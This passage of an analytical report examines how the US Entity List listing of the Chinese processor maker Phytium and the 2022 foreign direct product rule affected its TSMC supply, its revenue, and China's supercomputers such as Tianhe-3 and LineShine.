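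The description of the products is partly right. Feldman reports that Phytium developed the 4-core FT-1500A for personal computers and light servers, and the 16-core version for web, cloud and database servers. But it aimed the FT-2000/64 at high-performance servers, and CARDC's papers show that a PLA-run laboratory used both series. If Phytium knew of this, its assurance to Alchip about civilian clients was false. Phytium may not have known where every chip went, because computer makers buy processors and sell finished machines. But CARDC's part in Tianhe-3 makes ignorance less likely.

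Alchip also had some reason for doubt. In a 2018 news release, it mentioned work with "China's National Supercomputing Center", which had been on the Entity List for three years. A signed promise protects a supplier legally but does little to show where the chips end up.

TSMC told the newspaper that it obeyed all laws and export controls and was not aware of any product it had made for a military end use. Taiwan News reported this as a denial that TSMC's products had ended up in weapons systems, but TSMC had said only that it was unaware of any military end use. Because TSMC dealt with Phytium through Alchip, it could truthfully have been unaware of CARDC's computer. Ou Si-fu, a fellow at a think tank that Taiwan's defence ministry co-founded, said that both the United States and China used TSMC's chips for military purposes. TSMC makes chips for the American F-35 fighter. Ou also said that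 Taiwan's export controls were relatively loose and had more loopholes than American ones.

The trade was legal at the time because Phytium was not yet on the Entity List, and restrictions on CARDC did not automatically extend to a company whose chips it used. Cadence, one of the American suppliers of design software, had given Phytium a "best paper" award at a 2018 conference. Asked for comment, Cadence did not reply, and its rival Synopsys said it followed the Entity List rules.

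On 9 April, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian called the blacklisting an abuse of power to preserve American "technological monopoly and hegemony", and said it would only make China more determined to innovate. In the remarks the newspaper quoted, he did not dispute that Phytium's chips had served military research.

### What the US government said

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) blacklisted Phytium. It took effect on 8 April and covers seven Chinese organisations: Phytium, two other chip businesses, and the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. It lists addresses for Phytium in Tianjin, Beijing, Guangzhou and Changsha.

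A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes with the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The standard is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation has been or is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. This standard is much lower than proof in court. Congress exempted such rules from the usual period for public comment, so Phytium had no public hearing beforehand.

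The committee gave the same grounds for all seven. It determined that they had acquired American items for activities contrary to US interests, and that their activities supported China's "military actors", its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The "and/or" means the statement would be true of Phytium even if it had supported only one of these. The rule contains no evidence specific to Phytium and mentions neither CARDC nor hypersonic weapons.

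Hypersonic weapons are mentioned only in the accompanying press release, the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021). The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named nuclear and hypersonic weapons there as examples of systems whose development needs supercomputers. According to the release, the seven entities were involved in building supercomputers for military users, modernisation efforts or weapons programmes. That description fits Phytium's work on the Tianhe machines, but it is not an official finding that Phytium's chips were used to simulate hypersonic missiles.

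The committee may well have had such evidence and kept it secret to protect its sources. The standard for listing requires specific facts, so the committee must have had some. Outsiders can reasonably infer from the listing that several US departments considered Phytium a military supplier, but they cannot check the departments' reasons.

The listing also does not independently confirm the newspaper's story, because the officials and the reporters' sources may have relied on the same information. The article probably did not prompt the rule, though. The rule's docket number, 210406-0076, appears to contain the date 6 April 2021, which suggests that officials had prepared the rule before the article came out.

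Exporters need a licence to supply Phytium with any item covered by US export rules. The usual exceptions do not apply, and officials presume that they will refuse applications. Caixin's *U.S. Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021) describes the list as a ban on exports from American companies, which is close to its practical effect but slightly stronger than the rule. Goods made abroad were treated separately, and Martin (2021) reported at the time that the listing would not stop Phytium from buying from TSMC.

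### The 2015 listing of NUDT

The Commerce Department was more specific when it listed NUDT in February 2015, together with the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. It wrote in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that NUDT had used processors and other parts from the United States to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. The department said it believed both machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities", but this notice, too, included no underlying evidence.

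That listing strengthens the case that NUDT's supercomputers served weapons programmes. It does little to link Phytium's chips to hypersonic missiles, because the stated concern was nuclear and American chips did nearly all the calculating in both machines.

Later statements also concern supercomputers in general. In October 2022 the US government justified broader chip controls partly by China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, hypersonics and other advanced missiles (quoted in SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*). In The Washington Times (2025), the China specialist L.J. Eads called the Tianhe computers critical infrastructure for PLA work that includes hypersonic weapons. Eads had examined more than 100 scientific studies from 2016 to 2024 that used these machines and had American co-authors, some from the Argonne, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos national laboratories.

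## Losing TSMC and what followed

The argument for cutting off Phytium's chip supply is that weapons designers with slower computers can simulate fewer designs or must simulate them in less detail. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which legally barred TSMC from making chips for Phytium, is meant to keep advanced computing out of China's military programmes.

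Critics expect such controls to speed up Chinese self-reliance while doing little harm to China's military. A weapons laboratory needs few processors compared with a country's government offices, and the state can give it priority for whatever chips Chinese factories make. Chinese suppliers also gain money and experience from the orders that foreign suppliers lose.

The experts in the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*, published a week after the April 2021 blacklisting, expected real but limited harm. Francis Lau, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong, thought China would struggle to keep its leading position in supercomputing because its machines used mostly American-built components. William Li, who had worked for a big Chinese supercomputer manufacturer, thought the sanctions would slow the industry but not wreck it.

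### An order at TSMC in April 2021

Suppose that Phytium wanted another batch of its S2500 server processors in mid-April 2021. Alchip would place the order with TSMC in Taiwan.

The US export rules behind the Entity List mainly cover goods in or from the United States, and foreign goods with enough controlled American content. They would not normally cover a processor made in a Taiwanese factory, even one made with American software and machines. Washington had applied the foreign direct product rule to the telecoms company Huawei, which extended US controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology. It did not apply the rule to Phytium in 2021, as Caixin noted, so the chips remained legal to sell.

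TSMC nevertheless stopped taking new orders from Phytium, according to the South China Morning Post. The company would not discuss the matter, but said it would follow the law and the export restrictions. It was most likely being cautious, since it had already lost Huawei's business because of the stricter rule and had reason to think Phytium might be next.

The newspaper also wrote that companies using US technology needed American approval to trade with anyone on the list. This claim was too broad in April 2021, but it became roughly true for Phytium's Taiwanese chips 18 months later.

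### The same order after October 2022

On 21 October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List. They include all seven organisations listed in April 2021, one of which is Phytium, and the four listed in February 2015, one of which is NUDT. Lawyers call them "footnote 4" entities, after the mark beside their names.

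The rule covers the batch of S2500s if it meets two tests, one on how TSMC made the chips and one on who will receive them. A legal alert on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish, describes the tests.

There are two ways to pass the manufacturing test:

- The chip is the direct product of certain technology or software under US export rules. The list covers specified kinds for electronics, computing, telecommunications and information security.
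- The factory, or a major component of it, is itself the direct product of such technology or software from the United States. The component may come from any country.

TSMC used American machines in its factories, so the batch would meet the second test even if Phytium had designed the chip without American software.

The recipient test depends on what the supplier knows, and again there are two ways to pass:

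- The supplier knows that the chip will go into a part or machine that a footnote 4 entity makes, buys or orders, or will help to develop or produce one.
- The supplier knows that such an entity is involved in the deal as buyer, recipient or end user.

TSMC would know that the S2500s were for Phytium, so ordering through Alchip would make no difference. TSMC would still need an American licence, which it was unlikely to get. The wording also covers much more than Phytium's own products. For example, a foreign memory maker would need a licence to supply chips that it knew were for a server NUDT had ordered.

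A separate supercomputer rule uses the same manufacturing tests but applies based on the use rather than the customer. It covers machines in China that can do at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second and fit within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). CARDC's petascale computer of 2016 was probably well below the speed threshold. For a laboratory with a computer of that speed, the rule on Phytium was the more serious obstacle.

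The October 2022 package also made it harder for Phytium to replace TSMC. Suppliers now needed a licence to send any item subject to US export rules to a Chinese factory that made logic chips, which include processors, at 16/14 nm or below. Phytium's S2500 and D2000 are both in that range.

### The damage in 2021

Alchip suffered immediately. The Taipei Times reported that Alchip had halted shipments to Phytium and suspended all production planned for it. So even if TSMC finished the chips it had already started, Phytium could not count on receiving them.

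Phytium had provided about 39 percent of Alchip's revenue in 2020, or roughly $97 million, and Alchip warned that the loss could cut its 2021 revenue by as much as 25 percent. Its shares fell 28 percent in four trading sessions.

Alchip still expected to grow by at least 20 percent that year, because it had plenty of other customers and its designers were fully booked. Growth of 20 percent would have meant revenue of about $298 million. A month earlier, Alchip had been confident of reaching the $320 million to $330 million that analysts had projected.

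Phytium lost its manufacturer while its sales were growing rapidly. According to Caixin, it delivered 1.5 million processors in 2020, up from 200,000 in 2019, and about 80 percent of them went to government clients. The delivery figures are Phytium's own, but Alchip's accounts make them believable. Alchip's revenue from Phytium was about $65 per processor delivered in 2020, which is plausible if most were small desktop chips.

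That customer base gave Phytium some protection. A private company that could not get Phytium processors would probably have bought Intel ones, but Chinese government offices were under orders to move away from foreign chips, so they were more likely to buy from another Chinese supplier or delay the purchase.

### What China Greatwall's accounts show

The best financial evidence on Phytium after 2021 comes from China Greatwall (中国长城), the listed computer maker that held 35 percent of it at the time of the blacklisting. The investor note *业绩大幅改善，围绕飞腾 CPU 布局 AI 算力* (曹, 2026) still describes China Greatwall as Phytium's largest shareholder.

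Phytium is an associate of China Greatwall, not a subsidiary, so the group's revenue excludes Phytium's sales and its results are a poor guide to Phytium. 中国长城 (2026) reports revenue of 15.8 billion yuan for 2025, up 11 percent, and a net loss of 56 million. For the first half of 2026, 中国长城 reports revenue of 8.0 billion yuan, up 25 percent, and a net profit of 312 million. Without one-off items, the group would have lost 316 million in that half.

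中国长城 records its share of its associates' results, so they affect its profit. In the first quarter of 2026, associates and joint ventures cost it 75 million yuan, up from 51 million a year earlier. The company blames "some" associates without naming them. It has more than a dozen, so it is unclear whether Phytium was among the weak ones.

According to 中国长城's *2024年年度报告全文* (2025), the group bought 451 million yuan of goods from Phytium in 2024, almost three times the 156 million it bought in 2023. So Phytium was still delivering products in quantity two years after the foreign direct product rule took effect.

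The increase probably exaggerates the recovery, though. At the start of 2024, China Greatwall had 396 million yuan in advance payments outstanding with Phytium, and by the end of the year only 1.4 million remained. It had probably already paid for much of what it bought in 2024. Its purchases from KylinSoft fell from 19.4 million yuan to 18.6 million. If China Greatwall had tripled its output of Phytium computers, it would probably have bought more copies of Kylin, although some customers buy the operating system separately.

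Sanctions also cannot explain every weak year. China Greatwall had invested in new production lines for Chinese-designed computers, and 中国长城 attributes the lines' disappointing results to slower demand. Phytium could have lost sales for the same reason even if TSMC had still been making its chips.

China Greatwall had also set aside 300 million yuan from a 2022 share sale for research on "key chips". By the end of 2024 it had spent none of it, citing changes in the market and in its own strategy. The project may not have concerned Phytium's processors, but the delay does not suggest a rush to replace what TSMC had supplied.

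### Who makes the chips now

Phytium has released new processors since 2021. China Greatwall has built a server around one of them, the 80-core S5000C-E, according to 曹. The D3000 desktop processor has eight cores of a newer design, the FTC862, and supports newer memory and faster connections.

The manufacturer of these chips and the process it uses are both unconfirmed. The most likely candidate is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. The same American rule would have applied to any other advanced foundry abroad, because they all use American equipment. The chips are also unlikely to be leftover stock. Phytium could have stored S2500s and D2000s from before the cutoff, but to stockpile D3000s it would have needed TSMC to make a large supply of them by April 2021, when Phytium's customers were still installing the D2000.

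Sources also conflict on what Phytium had in stock in 2021. The South China Morning Post wrote that the company would have to supply its server products from a stockpile of 7 nm chips, which Chinese factories could not yet make in bulk. But Phytium's newest server processor on sale, the S2500, was a 16 nm chip according to published specifications, and the 7 nm S5000 was still being planned. The stockpile therefore probably consisted of 16 nm chips, and the newspaper may have taken the 7 nm figure from Phytium's roadmap.

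The difference affects how much harm the cutoff did. SMIC could already make 14 nm chips in 2021, so it might have been able to replace TSMC for a 16 nm product, though engineers would still have had to adapt the design to SMIC's process. SMIC had no comparable process for a 7 nm product.

Phytium may have had a second supplier before the blacklisting. Published lists give the D2000's process as 14 nm, which is SMIC's name for this generation, while TSMC calls its version 16 nm. This is only weak evidence, because people often use the two labels loosely.

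### State buyers and the bank order

Chinese policy gives some customers reasons other than speed or price to choose Phytium's chips. The state assessment that Kylin's V11 SP1 passed at Level II in September 2026 also covers processors.

The assessments keep out most foreign competition, but Phytium still has Chinese rivals. In the same month, the processor maker Zhaoxin announced in a press release that its KH-50000 server chip had also reached Level II (兆芯 (2026)). If Phytium runs short of chips, an office can choose another approved processor and still run Kylin. KylinSoft was thus much less exposed than Phytium to the loss of TSMC.

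The best recent sign of demand for Phytium's processors is a large state-owned bank's order for more than 130,000 computers with the D3000, reported in 快科技's *国产CPU再下一城！飞腾腾锐D3000狂揽国有银行超13万台大单* (2026). These included all of the all-in-one computers in the bank's purchase and a large share of the ordinary desktops.

That order equals nearly two thirds of all the processors Phytium delivered in 2019, but only about 9 percent of its 2020 total. The evidence for it is thin. A technology news site posted the article on a platform for user uploads, and the article quotes only Phytium, which calls the order a milestone. It doesn't name the bank, so readers cannot check the figure against the bank's tender results. It also describes only a winning bid, and the computers may take months to arrive.

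If the order is genuine, it suggests that Phytium can again promise chips in large numbers, though not that it has caught up technically. The same article puts the D3000 close to Intel's tenth-generation Core i5, from 2019 and 2020. That is good enough for a bank counter, and the bank probably cared more about whether its software and printers would work.

### Tianhe-3 and LineShine

Office computers are weak evidence of whether the controls hurt the PLA. The supercomputers are better evidence, although China has published little about some of them.

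Tianhe-3 combines Phytium's 2000-series processors with NUDT's Matrix accelerators, chips that do much of the heavy arithmetic. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, estimates that a prototype reached 1.3 exaflops, or 1.3 million trillion calculations a second, on the standard test in late 2021. The American machine Frontier, which entered service in May 2022, reached 1.19 exaflops. Morgan estimates that the full Tianhe-3 reached about 1.57 exaflops in December 2023.

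If these estimates are right, the blacklisting did not stop NUDT from completing one of the world's fastest computers. But Tianhe-3 is weak evidence that China could build such machines without TSMC. Its Phytium processors are an older design that TSMC was making before April 2021, so the builders could have received them by then. The prototype also ran a year before the foreign direct product rule covered Phytium and NUDT.

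LineShine is a stronger case. It entered the TOP500 in first place in June 2026, with more than two exaflops (Wang, 2026, *China's LineShine supercomputer tops TOP500, but AI lead remains unclear*). No Chinese machine had led the ranking since 2017. LineShine uses general-purpose processors without separate accelerators. The ranking's test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which physical simulations often need, so the result is more relevant to weapons design than to AI.

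Its processor, the LX2, was designed by the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen with Huawei, Morgan reports, and is not a Phytium product. The United States had put the Shenzhen centre on the Entity List in the same notice as Phytium, and five years later the centre had the fastest computer in the ranking. That is evidence against the hope that controls would keep China out of advanced supercomputing. It doesn't show that Phytium recovered, and Huawei may even have taken over work that Phytium might once have done.

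LineShine also does not prove that the 2021 blacklisting caused the progress. China deployed Sunway TaihuLight, its first supercomputer with entirely Chinese-made chips, in 2015, according to the South China Morning Post. Processors take years to develop, so work on its chips must have started before the first supercomputer sanctions in February 2015. American controls may then have brought more money and urgency to China's chip development.

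The strongest support for the critics' argument about military cost is how few processors a supercomputer needs. The roughly 1,950 Phytium chips that would have given CARDC a petascale computer equal 0.13 percent of the processors Phytium delivered in 2020. Even LineShine has only about 45,000 processors, judging by its 13.79 million cores and 304 active cores per chip. A government that wanted to supply its weapons laboratories first could do so from a small stockpile or a factory with poor yields.

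The controls still put China at a disadvantage. Morgan writes that Chinese exascale machines built with older processes run hot, take up a lot of space and are presumably expensive, though China can afford them. Delay may matter more to the PLA than money. CARDC's missile researchers were already short of computing power in 2018, so any years they spent waiting for better machines would have limited what they could study.
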